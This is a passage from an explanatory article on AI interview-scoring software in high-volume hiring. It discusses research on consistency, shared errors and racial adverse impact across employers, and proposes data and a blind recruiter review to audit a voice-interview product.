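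The best argument for AI scoring is that it applies the same criteria to everyone. In the Philippines, human recruiters' offer rates differed widely even though they followed the same guidelines. Some of that variation came from differences in local applicant pools and job openings, but an applicant's chances probably also depended on who reviewed the interview.

Employers that rely on the same software may share its errors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined about four million applications that one vendor's software had screened for 150 employers. The software evaluated applications rather than interviews. Under the four-fifths rule, 10.6 percent of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. The adverse impact did not appear when the researchers pooled all the positions.

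The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), 10 percent of those who sent four applications through the vendor's system were rejected every time, more than expected if the decisions were independent. An earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, which did not focus on AI, showed no such excess. An applicant whose accent puts off one human recruiter may do better with the next, but if a scoring model misjudges her, she may get the same result from every employer that uses it. Connect Talent asks different questions for each job, which should weaken this effect.

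### How to test Connect Talent directly

The findings about the interview conversation are the most likely to apply to Connect Talent, which also conducts adaptive voice interviews of 10 to 20 minutes for high-volume jobs. Jabarian considers voice AI best suited to this kind of hiring. However, the Philippine applicants were competing for call-center work, where speaking well on the phone is a bigger part of the job than it is in stockroom work.

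The scoring and transcription studies identify problems to look for, but they can't establish that AWS's software has them. The experiments on reviewers apply to the 200 applicants whom the retailer's recruiter sees, and say little about the 800 who get no review at all. To find out how the product performs, outside researchers would need the following data:

- each applicant's competency scores, the job, the model version, and the sex, race, age, first language and any disability the applicant chose to disclose
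- a sample of recordings with transcripts made by people, and new scores for the corrected transcripts
- repeated scores for the same interviews, to show how much the results vary by chance
- each employer's cut-off, which briefs its recruiters opened and how often they disagreed with the scores
- the number of people in each group who refused, hung up or had technical problems
- the later performance and retention of the people hired

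AWS controls the scoring, so it would have to supply the new scores. Employers hold most of the information on cut-offs, decisions and job performance. Neither could simply publish the recordings, but both could give researchers confidential access. The Stanford study shows that outsiders can examine a vendor's records on a large scale.

The retailer could begin testing without AWS. Its recruiter could read 100 interviews drawn at random from the 800 below the cut-off, mixed with 100 from the shortlist, without seeing the scores. At five minutes each, the 200 interviews would take about 17 hours. If she wanted to advance 10 of the 100 low scorers, the cut-off had probably excluded between 40 and 140 people in New York whom she would have advanced. The retailer could also submit pairs of scripted answers, one hedged and one confident, and compare their scores.

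The recruiter's opinion doesn't prove who would do the job well. To learn that, the retailer would have to hire some applicants regardless of their scores and follow their work, because hiring only high scorers would never show how the others would have done. The test would also need far more hires than the New York store's 50 a season. Jabarian and Henkel had about 4,700 accepted offers when they detected a difference of 3.6 percentage points in one-month retention. Only a large employer, or AWS with the cooperation of many smaller ones, could run such a test.
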